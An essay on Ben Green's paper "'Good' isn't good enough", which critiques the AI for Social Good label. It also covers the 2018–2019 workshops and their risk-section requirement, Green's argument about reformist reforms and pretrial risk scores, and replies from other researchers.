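# Ben Green's "'Good' isn't good enough" and the critique of AI for Social Good

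## The AI for Social Good label and how its workshops handled harm

"'Good' isn't good enough" is a short paper that Ben Green, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, presented in December 2019 at a workshop called AI for Social Good. Green argued that computer scientists had no worked-out account of what "good" means or of how technical work changes society. The paper matters partly because the workshop's organisers had spent a year gathering researchers under the AI for Social Good label and had only just begun to require them to write about harm.

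### Where the label came from

AI for social good, or AI4SG, is research and project work that applies AI to social problems such as health, poverty or the environment and presents this as its purpose. Because the label depends on this stated purpose, software that schedules hospital beds may help many patients without being called AI4SG, and a project can keep the name even if it helps nobody. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, call AI4SG a "capacious label" because it covers gains in welfare as well as rights, justice and transparency.

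Critics often accuse such work of techno-solutionism, or treating a social or political problem as one that a technical product can solve. Evgeny Morozov popularized the idea in his 2013 book, *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He objected mainly to makers settling on an answer before they had properly examined the question, and less to their products failing. For example, a city practices solutionism if it responds to homelessness with a better algorithm for matching people to shelter beds but never discusses the housing shortage, even if the algorithm works well. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) uses "technological solutionism" more narrowly, for the tendency he finds in ethics codes for data scientists to treat better design as the key to ethical technology.

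The label grew out of an earlier one, "data science for social good". The University of Chicago started a summer fellowship of that name in 2013, in which students worked on data projects for governments and charities, and KDD, the main data-mining conference, took social good as its theme in 2014. Over the next few years "AI" replaced "data science". In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-sponsored a public workshop in Washington on AI for social good. By the end of 2018 Google had a programme of that name, Microsoft had one called AI for Good, and the Montreal company Element AI had an AI for Good team. Some people worked under both labels, including Rayid Ghani, who founded the Chicago fellowship and is listed as an organiser on ICLR's *AI for Social Good* (2019) page, which announces the second of the workshops.

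### The first three workshops

The four AI for Social Good workshops took place between December 2018 and December 2019 at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who then directed the Montreal institute Mila, opened the first and the last. Workshops at these conferences are one-day side meetings where authors submit short papers that are reviewed but not published in formal proceedings.

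AI for Social Good's *Call for Papers* (2018) for the first workshop, at NeurIPS 2018, invited four-page papers "showcasing actual results and demonstrating beneficial effects on society" and two-page proposals to put before scientists and funders. The organisers took their topics from the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, which United Nations members adopted in 2015. The call listed "Ethics, Privacy, and Security" as a possible paper topic, alongside agriculture and urban planning, but it did not ask people submitting papers on agriculture, for example, to discuss what might go wrong.

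In the abstract on NeurIPS's *AI for social good* page, the organisers of the first workshop called the definition of social good "essential to this workshop" and promised panels on it with social scholars. The programme published by AI for Social Good lists a panel on bias, with Timnit Gebru of Google's Ethical AI team and an official from New York City's human rights commission. It also lists a panel on how to work with charities and a closing one on what counts as "good" for companies and universities and why they might pursue it. Speakers therefore discussed harm from the first workshop on, but researchers presenting their work there were not required to address it.

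AI for Social Good issued its next two calls, both titled *Aim and scope* (2019), for ICLR in May and ICML in June. Both kept the sentence about beneficial effects but dropped the ethics topic, and neither mentions risk. They also kept a track for projects not yet put into practice, but replaced the two-page proposal with an application form. According to the calls, the form's questions served to estimate a proposal's feasibility, its impact, and the importance of data to it.

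This may be because the organisers thought there was too little AI4SG, a problem that a workshop could sensibly address. The ICLR organisers wrote on their page that researchers have little incentive to tackle social problems, and that those who want to help have trouble finding a problem to work on. The page for ICML's *AI For Social Good (AISG)* (2019) lists a similar pair of obstacles, "two clear conundrums", as a lack of incentives and a lack of conferences and journals. Still, it would be unfair to call the organisers naive. Kentaro Toyama, one of the ICLR organisers, argues in his book *Geek Heresy* that technology amplifies whatever intentions and capacities people already have, and the ICLR call particularly encouraged work that could "meaningfully amplify existing efforts".

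### The call of December 2019

The requirement to write about risk began with the fourth workshop. Its abstract, on NeurIPS's *Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good* page, still begins with the lack of incentives and venues, but adds that "deployed systems often produce unintended negative consequences" and that there is little agreement on how public policy should address them. The workshop was "joint" because it merged three groups that had worked separately: people who build applications, applied ethicists and AI policy researchers. AI for Social Good's *Call for Papers* (2019) gave each group a track.

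Track 1, "Producing Good Outcomes", continued from the earlier workshops, taking the Sustainable Development Goals as inspiration and restoring the ethics topic. The organisers now wanted authors to say who would use a system and what successful use would require. They also required "every submission" to include a section on its limitations, risks and possible unintended harm, the first such requirement in the four calls. The requirement appears in the description of Track 1, so authors in other tracks could have thought it did not apply to them, although "every submission" suggests it did.

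Track 2, "From malicious use to responsible AI", started from the premise that all intelligent systems can do harm, "including those developed to produce 'good' outcomes". The organisers adopted the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018) as their taxonomy of ethical requirements. The Université de Montréal launched the declaration and drew on public consultation to write it. Its ten principles include well-being, autonomy, privacy, equity and democratic participation. The track was for case studies of projects inspired by the development goals or of systems already in use in fields such as immigration, insurance and health.

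In Track 3, on public policy, the organisers asked outright what "social good" means when a society uses AI and machine learning, and whether the field could move beyond trading "good" off against utility or profit.

That is close to Green's own question, and the organisers published it months before he spoke. But they put it in the policy track, so someone with a classifier for crop diseases could submit to Track 1 and rely on the list of development goals to show that the work counted as social good. Many researchers still use the goals this way. *NLP for Social Good* (2025), a survey of language-processing research, uses them as its measure of positive impact and concedes that this is an assumption, since useful work may fall outside the goals. The critics worry more about work that falls within a goal but does no good.

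The organisers warned in the call that they would reject over-length or wrongly formatted papers without review, but they set no penalty for leaving out the risk section and did not say how reviewers should weigh one. Including the section also left less room for results, since papers were limited to four pages, including figures. On the AI for Social Good workshop's home page, the organisers went further. They encouraged a team working on poverty, for example, to adopt an ethical framework, apply it and report its strengths and weaknesses before recommending a policy. The corresponding request in the call was only to explore "ethical and practical challenges".

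### How authors filled in the risk section

Calls and programmes are good evidence of what organisers asked for and whom they invited, but they cannot show whether anyone worked differently as a result. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues credit the 2019 workshop with foregrounding "limitation statements". The call did so, but the papers are less consistent. AI for Social Good's *Accepted Papers* page has 32 entries for Track 1. Of five examined as preprints, which may differ from the copies that reviewers saw, two have a headed section on limitations, one has a single paragraph on misuse, and two have neither.

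Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019), in *Towards better healthcare*, come closest to what the call asked for. They surveyed 150 healthcare practitioners about which of their tasks machines could take over and which they would like machines to take over. Under "Limitations and Social Impact", they admit that they asked only practitioners and that patients might want something different. They also warn against using the results to push automation that does not benefit society, but they don't describe how that might happen. Theirs is the only one of the five papers with a research question about whether the technology itself is desirable.

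In *Women, politics and Twitter*, Cuthbertson, Kearney and colleagues (2019) described ParityBOT, which detected hateful tweets aimed at women in politics and posted encouraging messages in response. They ran it during two Canadian elections. Their "Values and Limitations" section takes some risks of political bots seriously, and they put "bot" in the account's name and kept it from addressing users automatically. They were less concerned about errors, writing that a missed insult is "not necessarily bad" because the bot only posts positive messages. That is reasonable for the bot's replies, but they also used the classifier to report how much abuse candidates received (9,987 of 228,255 tweets in the federal election), and every missed insult lowers that count. Two years later, *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021), whose team included two of the original authors, examined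 these misses, including insults to prominent women that any human reader would have recognised.

*Hate Speech in Pixels* (Oriol Sabat, Canton Ferrer and Giro-i-Nieto, 2019), a paper on detecting hateful memes, includes a short paragraph on misuse. It describes how someone could run the detector over many pairs of images and captions and keep the most hateful combinations. The researchers collected their hateful examples by searching Google Images for phrases such as "muslim meme" and "jew meme", and labelled all the results as hate. They note some false positives among these as a flaw in the data, but they don't discuss a more ordinary risk, which is what a filter trained this way might do to harmless posts by or about Muslims and Jews.

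Kermode, Akturk and colleagues (2020), in *Objects of violence*, describe a tool that searches online video for weapons to help human rights investigators. Their paper has no risk section, but they insist that human experts verify every finding, and they caution that two investigations are too few to prove the tool's worth. Liu, Srikanth and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Social Media Trolls*, propose a method for tracking harassment around the #MeToo movement, and plan to later classify users or communities as "attacker, defender, propagator, or bystander". They raise an ethical concern about having people read and label offensive posts, but not about wrongly marking someone as an attacker.

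Five papers are too few to estimate a compliance rate. They do suggest that the workshop did not require the section for acceptance, unless some authors wrote one for the workshop and cut it from the preprint.

### Invited dissent

The organisers also invited speakers who doubted the enterprise. The keynote speaker at the ICML workshop was Luke Stark, a media historian then at Microsoft Research in Montreal. In the abstract of *AI for Whose Social Good?* (Stark, 2019), he said he would discuss two papers he had co-written, one on public statements in favour of ethical AI and the other on the professional codes of computer scientists and statisticians. He wanted to show what such texts assume and to broaden ideas about whose expertise counts in deciding what AI for social good should mean. His evidence came from ethics statements, so it bears only indirectly on actual AI4SG projects. Green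 later drew on the paper about public statements to claim that ethics codes treat technology as a force on a fixed path, which designers can adjust but not redirect. He used the paper about professional codes to argue that such codes seldom commit computer scientists to particular values.

The AI for Social Good workshop at NeurIPS 2019 included an hour-long panel on theories of change, or accounts of how an intervention is supposed to achieve its social aim. "This panel invites dissent", the organisers wrote in the workshop's *Schedule*, and they asked who defines social good, who benefits and over what period. One speaker, Rashida Richardson, directed policy research at the AI Now Institute in New York and had worked on surveillance for the New York Civil Liberties Union. Another, Sarah T. Hamid, was a prison abolitionist and organiser from Southern California who had campaigned against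 predictive policing and risk-assessment software. She had also co-founded a group that studies research partnerships which, in its view, use prisons as cheap test sites in the name of reform. Such projects could easily carry the AI4SG label. NeurIPS's *Towards a Social Good?* page also lists Prem Natarajan, a vice president in Amazon's Alexa unit, but the workshop's own schedule does not, and it is unclear whether he took part.

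Green, who gave a five-minute talk that afternoon, later described the audience's reaction in *Data Science as Political Action*, an essay he revised after the workshop. Two panellists had spoken about the harm AI does to communities of colour. Several computer scientists in the audience replied that nobody can know what the impacts of research will be, or prevent others from misusing its products. Green treats this reply as a form of "I'm just an engineer", one of three arguments he sets out to rebut, and regards it as an excuse for giving up responsibility. He is a critic describing the exchange in one sentence, and the computer scientists might have put their point differently. Still, the reply as he reports it is hard to reconcile with the call. An author who thinks impacts are unknowable can list possible harms, as the risk section required, but will find it harder to describe the good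 a system would do, which the organisers asked for in the other half of the page.

### After 2019

The series seems to have stopped there, with no further edition at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. A workshop at IJCAI, another large AI conference, still used the name. Harvard CRCS's *IJCAI 2020 AI for Social Good workshop* (2020) page includes the question of how to deploy AI projects in an "ethical, inclusive, and accountable manner".

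The duty to write about harm also spread to papers outside AI for Social Good. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking all main conference authors for a statement of broader impact, which it later replaced with a checklist. The version reproduced in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) has authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and gives disinformation, surveillance and unfair treatment of particular groups as examples. Authors may answer that their work has no societal impact if they explain why, but those at the 2019 workshop could hardly have given that answer, because they had submitted their papers on the basis of their social impact.

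## Green's argument about "good" and political change

Green presented "'Good' isn't good enough" on 14 December 2019. The organisers had asked speakers to keep to three or four minutes, including questions. According to AI for Social Good's schedule, the paper won the best-paper award in the policy track.

Green makes the same argument at greater length in *Data Science as Political Action*. He posted that essay as a preprint in November 2018, revised it several times, and published a journal version in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue he edited. In the essay, he rebuts three arguments: "I'm just an engineer", that taking political stances is not a data scientist's job, and that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. Judging by a Chinese student's reading report, *"Good" isn't good enough 论文阅读报告*, the workshop paper covers the same material as his response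 to the third argument. The workshop paper's abstract contains both of Green's main claims, but the examples and most of the reasoning that follow come from the 2020 version of the essay.

### What counts as good

In the abstract of *"Good" isn't good enough*, Green says that computer scientists rely on "vague notions of what aspects of society are good or bad". In the essay, Green describes this as a "know it when you see it" approach, in which researchers use rough proxies such as "crime=bad" and "poverty=bad". Such a proxy identifies a problem but not what would count as solving it. Of two people who accept that crime is bad, one may want more police patrols and the other may want to stop treating drug possession as a crime.

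Green also searched several dictionaries for "social good" and found no entry. He eventually found a definition on Investopedia, a financial education website, which describes it as something that benefits the most people "in the largest possible way". This is weak evidence, since plenty of fields use terms that aren't in dictionaries. His better evidence is the range of projects that share the label. Some researchers have used data to hold police officers to account or to promote alternatives to jail, while others have predicted and classified crimes to help police investigations. "When the movement encompasses everything, it stands for nothing", he writes. That goes a bit far, because people in a movement can disagree and still have something in common. But the label would not help a funder choose between those two kinds of project.

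Green's main example is a project at the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society. The researchers planned to use game theory and machine learning to predict and prevent the behaviour of "adversarial groups". They first discussed ISIS and Jabhat al-Nusra but soon turned to street gangs. The project's only publication was a paper by Seo and colleagues (2018) on classifying crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related or not. Their neural network used police records of the weapon, the number of suspects, the neighbourhood and the type of place.

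Green objects to treating gang members like terrorists, which he links to a long history of police adopting military methods in poor and minority neighbourhoods. He also objects that the researchers took the Los Angeles Police Department's gang data at face value, although the data are notoriously biased and the department has a long record of abusing minorities in the name of suppressing gangs. If the police decide which past crimes were gang-related, a classifier's accuracy score measures only how often it agrees with them. When critics said the work might harm minority communities, a senior author replied, "It's basic research."

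VentureBeat's opinion article *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) took up Green's criticism three weeks before the workshop. The classifier case shows that researchers can call a project good when many of the people it concerns would call it bad. However, Green does not report that any police force used the classifier, so the case is stronger evidence of a contested assumption than of harm.

Green thinks the vagueness of "good" favours people who already have power. If nobody has to define the word, powerful people can present their own view of what is good as neutral fact, and anyone who objects will look political. He wants data scientists to admit that they disagree about what is good and to argue about it, rather than all adopt one definition.

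Green makes one exception, for Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research group whose stated aim is to improve access to opportunity, especially for communities that have had little of it. In *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, Abebe and Goldner (2018) describe the group's work on allocating affordable housing, designing health insurance markets and setting subsidies to reduce inequality. The aim at least identifies who should benefit, but not how much a project should change. A group could pursue this aim for years by allocating affordable flats more fairly, without adding any.

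Green's abstract uses the phrase "limited discourse", which is about right for the workshop. The Track 1 best paper, by Esther Rolf and colleagues, was about balancing competing objectives that nobody can measure exactly, such as user engagement and video quality on YouTube. That helps once someone has chosen the objectives. In Track 2, Roel Dobbe and colleagues won the best-poster award for work on what designers should do when people disagree about values. They proposed building channels for dissent into development. So some researchers were already working on Green's question, but a team with a crop-disease classifier could easily have missed their work.

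### Small steps and distant goals

Green's second claim is that even a team that has decided what it means by "good" probably still has no theory of change. In the abstract, he writes that the field "rarely considers the types of social change that result from algorithmic interventions".

Green thinks the saying "don't let the perfect be the enemy of the good" hides this gap. People who use it tend to treat "the perfect" as a utopia that isn't worth discussing, and assume that any step against crime or poverty is progress. Green argues that nobody can tell whether a step is progress without some idea of where it should lead, and that people with different ideals will favour different steps.

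Green sorts these steps using a distinction from André Gorz, a French social philosopher who wrote about reform and the labour movement in the 1960s. A reformist reform accepts the aims and limits of the existing system and does what is feasible within them. A non-reformist reform is also partial, but its supporters start from what people need and choose a change that leads towards a system able to provide it. A better algorithm for assigning shelter beds, for example, would be reformist. A city that started from everyone's need for a home might instead buy a few empty buildings and turn them into flats, which would be just as modest a first step but would lead towards housing everyone.

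Green says that nearly everything data scientists propose is reformist, because they usually take a system's goals as given and try to meet them more accurately or efficiently. He accepts that such reforms can be valuable "under the right conditions", and cites projects from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship as examples of productive work. He distinguishes reformist from non-reformist reforms by how people arrive at them, and says that the two may look alike from outside. This creates a difficulty, because he also wants data scientists to judge their work by its effects. Two groups could campaign for the same law, one for reformist reasons and the other for non-reformist ones, and the law would have the same effects either way.

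Green says that when the field keeps making small improvements close to the status quo, it acts like a greedy algorithm, which takes the best immediate step each time. It may soon reach a local maximum, a point from which every small step makes things worse, and never find much better solutions further away.

A hypothetical example, not Green's, shows how this happens. Nine possible policies are arranged in a row, each with a score for how well people would live under it. Policy 1 is in force today.

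| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A government that moves one place at a time, and only to a higher score, goes from policy 1 to policy 2 to policy 3. It stops there, with a score of 5, because the policies on either side score 4 and 3. Policy 8 scores 9, but the government would have to accept scores of 3 and then 1 to reach it one place at a time. If it could compare policies up to four places away, it would jump from policy 3 to policy 7 and then step to policy 8.

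Green argues that data scientists would never accept a greedy algorithm for a complex optimisation problem, so they should not accept the equivalent in politics. He adds in a footnote that when they cannot find the best solution to a technical problem, they still work out how good their approximation is, and he wants the same rigour for political problems.

### Bail and pretrial detention

Green applies this argument to American courts, where a judge can require defendants to pay money to go free until trial. Those who cannot pay stay in jail without having been convicted. Many reformers proposed replacing this system of cash bail with pretrial risk assessment, in which judges decide whom to detain with the help of a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. Supporters included data scientists, criminal defence organisations and two US senators, Kamala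 Harris and Rand Paul.

Such a score could easily be better than cash bail. But Green compares it with a different partial reform, ending both cash bail and pretrial detention. People who favour the score think it is right to jail some defendants before trial and want a better way of choosing them, while those who favour abolition think pretrial detention itself is wrong. Making the score fairer or more accurate does not help settle that disagreement, and Green says the two sides can see what divides them only if they describe the society they want.

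He also thinks that adopting the score can make abolition harder by making detention look more legitimate, shifting control to unaccountable private companies, and letting officials take credit for reform while they block more substantial change. His argument depends heavily on these effects, because without them the score would be a small improvement on the way to a larger one. For most of them, he cites other research and does not show that they occurred in a particular state.

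Green is less convincing on whether abolishing pretrial detention is achievable. He cites one survey in which 71 per cent of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and another in which 46 per cent of voters nationwide supported ending cash bail, with 24 per cent opposed. The first survey leaves out violent felonies and the second is about cash bail, so neither shows support for ending pretrial detention altogether.

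Some reformers turned against risk scores. More than 100 advocacy groups signed a statement of concern in July 2018, and in February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted the scores, withdrew its support. Green takes this as a sign that advocates had recognized a false promise. The reversals also suggest that people who back a small reform can still change their minds, which counts a little against the idea that they get stuck.

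New Jersey and Illinois come closest to having tried the two options. Under a law that took effect in January 2017, New Jersey nearly stopped using cash bail and gave judges a risk score. The state courts reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, while the shares of released defendants who missed court or faced new charges rose slightly. The risk score doesn't account for the whole drop in jail numbers. Part of it came before the law took effect, the law also set deadlines for trials, and police began to issue more summonses in place of arrest warrants. Black people made up about 54 per cent of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018.

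Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that in the first year jail populations fell by about 14 per cent in Cook County and other urban areas and by about 25 per cent in rural ones. Courts also issued slightly fewer warrants for missed appearances.

Neither state ended pretrial detention. New Jersey's voters had amended the state constitution in 2014 to let judges hold some defendants without bail, and in Illinois judges can still, after a hearing, detain people charged with certain offences. Illinois also lets courts consult risk scores, though not as the only reason for detaining someone. The figures are therefore not enough to choose between Green's two visions. But New Jersey's package, which he would call reformist, coincided with a drop of thousands in the number of people in jail, which is considerable evidence against the charge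 that such reforms are superficial. The racial make-up of the state's jails did not change, as he would have predicted.

### What Green asks of computer scientists

Green wants researchers to state and defend the political commitments behind a project instead of just calling it good, as they do now. He wants them to consider the long-term effects of technical interventions. He also wants them to compare an algorithm both with doing nothing and with other reforms, including ones that involve no technology, and to stop treating technical knowledge as superior to other kinds. The call to compare reforms comes from the essay, and the other points are in the abstract.

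The gang-crime team, for instance, would have had to say whether it wanted more convictions or fewer shootings. It would have asked people in the neighbourhoods concerned for their views and compared its classifier with alternatives such as paying outreach workers to calm disputes, and it might have decided not to build anything.

Green expects most data scientists to change their practice gradually. They become interested in social problems, discover through the work how political those problems are, put their existing methods to different uses, and eventually develop new methods. He would also require all of them to learn the basics of the social study of science and technology, which he considers as essential as statistics.

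Socially useful work may not help researchers' careers. Green notes that many departments and conferences do not count it as research unless it first makes a technical contribution. The 2019 workshop was less strict, and its call said that models did not need "outstanding theoretical novelty". The preference for technical novelty seems to have persisted elsewhere, since *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) asks the field to recognise researchers who help deploy machine learning without inventing a new method.

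Green has since developed his demands into an approach he calls "algorithmic realism", the title of his 2026 book from MIT Press, according to the Ford School's *Ben Green* page.

### When small steps are enough

Greedy algorithms sometimes find the best solution. Jeremy Kun, who blogs about mathematics and programming, counts the cases where they are optimal or nearly optimal among the best situations in computer science. For example, an engineer who has to connect a group of villages by cable as cheaply as possible can keep adding the cheapest link that does not close a loop. The engineer never has to reconsider a choice and still ends up with the cheapest network, because no early choice rules out the lowest total cost.

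The political equivalent would be a reform that does not make later reforms harder. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described a likely example at the workshop straight after Green's talk. He discussed software that finds broken sensors in a network of more than 500 African weather stations, so that the operators know when to send a technician. A working rain gauge seems unlikely to block a larger reform, though one could still ask who will use the data, or whether the money would be better spent on more technicians. Green accepts that working within an existing system is sometimes right, but he gives no test for distinguishing a case like this from bail.

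The analogy also works only if someone can score every policy, as in the invented example. In real politics people disagree about the scores, as Green argues in his first claim, and the scores change as people try policies out. His footnote asks researchers to "fully characterize the problem space", which nobody could do for a whole criminal justice system. They could do something more modest, such as listing the main alternatives and identifying which of them a project would make harder to achieve.

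In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank every value or foresee the results of a large change, so they do better to make small changes and correct their mistakes. Legislators can also partly reverse large changes. New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies in January 2020, but its legislators returned some discretion to judges in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Small steps also help people now, such as a defendant who could go home this month and would gain nothing from a better system in ten years.

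Green can accept much of Lindblom's argument, because Gorz's non-reformist reforms are partial too. The argument is a stronger objection to sweeping change than to small steps chosen with a long-term goal in mind. The remaining disagreement is over how well anyone can predict where a step will lead. Green's confidence seems excessive on bail and perhaps about right on policing, where he can point to a long history.

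Green's conclusion depends partly on his own politics. He says he is judging from a perspective of "substantive equality and anti-oppression", and he draws on the prison abolition movement when he discusses bail. A reader who thinks courts should hold some dangerous defendants before trial will not agree that risk scores move reform in the wrong direction. That reader could still accept that the dispute is political, and that anyone proposing a score should compare it with alternatives such as texting defendants to remind them of their court dates. Green's advice about method can therefore be accepted without abolitionism, but it is then much less radical, because it would rule out careless projects but not the careful ones he also opposes.

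### Four uses for computing

Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, who share many of Green's concerns, replied a few weeks after the workshop in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. Rediet Abebe helps run Mechanism Design for Social Good, the group Green had singled out for praise. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that technical work often treats the faults of the status quo as fixed, but argue that computing research is useful even to someone who wants fundamental change. They describe four roles for it.

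Researchers can use computing as a diagnostic, to measure a social problem. ProPublica's journalists did this in 2016 when they found that a risk score used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. Computing can also be a formalizer, because a program needs explicit definitions. To build a pretrial score, someone has to decide whether "risk" includes a missed appointment or only a violent crime, and the public can then debate that choice.

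The third role is rebuttal, or showing that technology cannot do what its promoters promise. In 2017, 54 researchers told the US immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably predict which visitors would contribute to society or commit crimes, and the authorities dropped the planned software the next year. Abebe and colleagues call the last role synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. A scandal over an automated welfare system, for example, can draw attention to how officials treated poor people long before they had computers.

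None of these roles requires anyone to put a new system into use, so the greedy-algorithm objection mostly does not apply to them. They have their own risks, which Abebe and colleagues discuss. Measuring a problem can become a substitute for acting on it, and a formal definition can leave out whatever is hard to count. The roles also cover only part of the work the 2019 workshop invited. ParityBOT diagnosed a problem by counting abusive tweets at women candidates, but it also intervened by posting encouraging replies, and Green's questions about aims and alternatives still apply to interventions.

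## Other arguments against the label, and the replies

Jared Moore also disliked the word "good", and in September 2019, three months before the workshop, he published a paper proposing a new name for the field. Moore had worked on AI4SG projects at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Mumbai and had read Green's longer essay. Other critics have objected less to the word than to the faith in technology behind it, or to the companies that use it.

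### Vagueness

Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, says that people in the field mostly judge whether a project is good by its subject, so that any work on health or poverty counts as good. Moore calls this the domain definition. But a project with a worthy subject can still handle people's data badly or make their lives worse. The UN's World Food Programme feeds hungry people, for example, but in February 2019 campaigners for responsible data use wrote it an open letter questioning its new partnership with Palantir, a data company that also makes crime-prediction software.

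Moore's alternative draws on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a policy by what people are actually able to do and be, such as get medical care or take part in politics. For Moore, a good intervention must empower people, address the structural conditions that oppress them, and work at least as well as other uses of similar resources. Moore imagines a smartphone app that screens babies for birth defects, designed with a West African community that has little access to health care. The app might pass if spending the same money on training medical staff would have provided less care. It meets the first and third conditions more clearly than the second, since it does nothing about why the community lacks doctors. Moore admits the test is still vague, and mainly wants people to argue about which test to use.

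Another argument is that AI itself can do harm. Training models takes energy, and low-paid workers label the data, often in exploitative conditions. Data can also end up serving a different purpose. Moore mentions data meant for directing help to parolees, which developers later used to predict which offenders would commit new crimes. Moore also counts everyone whose work an AI system depends on, including university cleaners and the teachers who taught the engineers mathematics. Including them adds little to the argument, because a vaccine depends on cleaners and teachers too. Energy and labelling are better examples, though a small model for spotting crop pests needs far less of both than a large language model.

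Moore concludes that people should call a project good only if they say what they mean by the word and show that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Until they do, "AI for not bad" would be a more honest name. That name doesn't quite follow from the argument, because a team that has never weighed its project's drawbacks hasn't shown that the project is not bad either.

Moore also answers some likely objections. One is that vague words do no harm, since people manage to regulate "energy" and "manufacturing" without exact definitions. Moore replies that the word "good" lets people feel pleased with themselves while wasting resources or propping up an oppressive system. Another objection is that the phrase is mere marketing, but Moore points out that it also appears in research papers and government plans. A harder objection is that the label marks a real difference, because modelling a disease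 is not the same as protecting credit card companies from fraud. Moore doesn't deny the difference, but still prefers to rename the field.

Moore also wrote the VentureBeat article, which came two months later and is milder. It describes prize-winning work at the Wadhwani Institute to help small farmers identify pests, and Moore is "confident in the good of this work". Moore asks every developer to say how they define social good, which is much closer to Green's position than a new name is.

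Hardcastle, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking AI for Good*, warn that "the good" may become an "empty signifier", a term with no conceptual or practical meaning. Anyone could then use it to justify a project without answering for the promised benefits. They also think the usual remedies fail, because citing the Sustainable Development Goals doesn't explain how a team will pursue them, and adopting universal ethical principles may lead it to overlook local conditions. They would first find out how a problem affects people and what those people already do about it, and only then ask whether AI could help. The advice is sensible, but so far it is a plan for a framework, and the researchers expect it to need many revisions.

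### Defining the term

One advantage of the development goals is that engineers did not invent them. In a white paper on AI and the goals, the UN Foundation (2026) calls them "not a policy blueprint" but a signal of what governments and their people think a good life requires. However, a list of goals does not answer Moore's objection to the domain definition.

A more ambitious reply from Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab was *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020). It defines AI4SG as designing, developing and deploying AI in ways that reduce problems harming human life or the natural world, or that enable "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable developments. Floridi and his colleagues wanted to prevent needless failures, such as IBM's cancer software, which lost doctors' trust after it suggested wrong treatments. They also worried about missed opportunities.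 Moore had criticised an earlier paper by Floridi for listing underuse of AI as a risk.

Floridi and colleagues reviewed 27 projects and drew from them seven factors that designers should consider.

| Factor | What designers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State what the system needs in order to work safely, and test it in small steps | Anti-poaching software assumed flat ground until field tests proved it wrong |
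| Safeguards against manipulation of predictors | Make it hard for people to game the inputs | A teacher could inflate maths grades to make a class look less at risk |
| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Consult the people affected, and let users ignore advice | People with cognitive disabilities can put off a reminder from the software |
| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain decisions in terms the audience understands, and state the system's goal | A network diagram confused shelter staff who were choosing homeless young people for HIV education |
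| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Keep to what people agreed to | A monitor of hospital hand-washing used depth images that hid people's identities |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant traits from the data, but keep those that matter | A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who were expecting a baby and ignored women |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people to decide what things mean | Software can predict how courts will read "violation", but judges should define it |

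Designers may leave out a factor only if they have a clear and morally defensible reason. These rules are useful, and designers who followed them would have noticed some of the problems Green saw in the gang-crime classifier, such as its reliance on biased police data.

But the factors do not settle what "good" means. Floridi and colleagues do not say to whom a "socially preferable" development should be preferable, and they leave the question of who decides for later research. They call the factors necessary but not sufficient, and say they are not offering a way to identify AI4SG projects. They consider sorting projects into "for social good" and "not for social good" "needlessly reductive". Their advice could therefore improve many projects without reducing the vagueness Moore found in the label.

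Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, gives two reasons why designing AI for social good is hard. People have conflicting interests, so they struggle to agree on a blueprint. Even if they agreed, society is too complex for anyone to predict what a well-meant intervention will do. For the second point, Mökander draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished orders that people construct from those that emerge without a plan, and argued that no central planner can have all the knowledge that individuals hold between them.

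Mökander still thinks design is worthwhile. He says policymakers should treat a problem as a whole, give those affected a say in changing the rules, introduce changes gradually, tolerate people's own choices and leave room for accidental discoveries. This view supports Green's claim that people disagree about the good but, like Lindblom's case for small changes, it makes Green's second claim harder to act on.

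### Good intentions and root causes

In November 2019 Mark Latonero, a human rights researcher, criticised techno-solutionism in an opinion piece for WIRED. Boston Global Forum's *AI For Good Is Often Bad* (2019) reproduces the opening, which describes his walk through an imitation African savannah at an MIT conference. Intel had built it to demonstrate TrailGuard AI, a camera system that spots suspected poachers and alerts park rangers. At the end of the walk, he saw his face on a screen, in a box labelled "poacher".

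A demonstration in a conference lobby is weak evidence of how often the system makes mistakes in a real park. But the system could plausibly give the same label to a villager walking home through a reserve, with armed rangers on the way. According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI for good can cause human rights harms without appropriate safeguards* (2019), Latonero thinks good intentions can "mask root causes" and the risks of experimenting on vulnerable people. He also objects to engineers in places like Silicon Valley taking on distant problems they know little about. Arora (2021), in *AI isn't going to save us*, also used TrailGuard as an example and criticized technology companies' "self-defined goodness".

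Latonero wants companies to keep trying, but to involve local people in the design and commission independent human rights assessments that could stop a project before it starts. He also gives Intel credit for promising to fix the demonstration.

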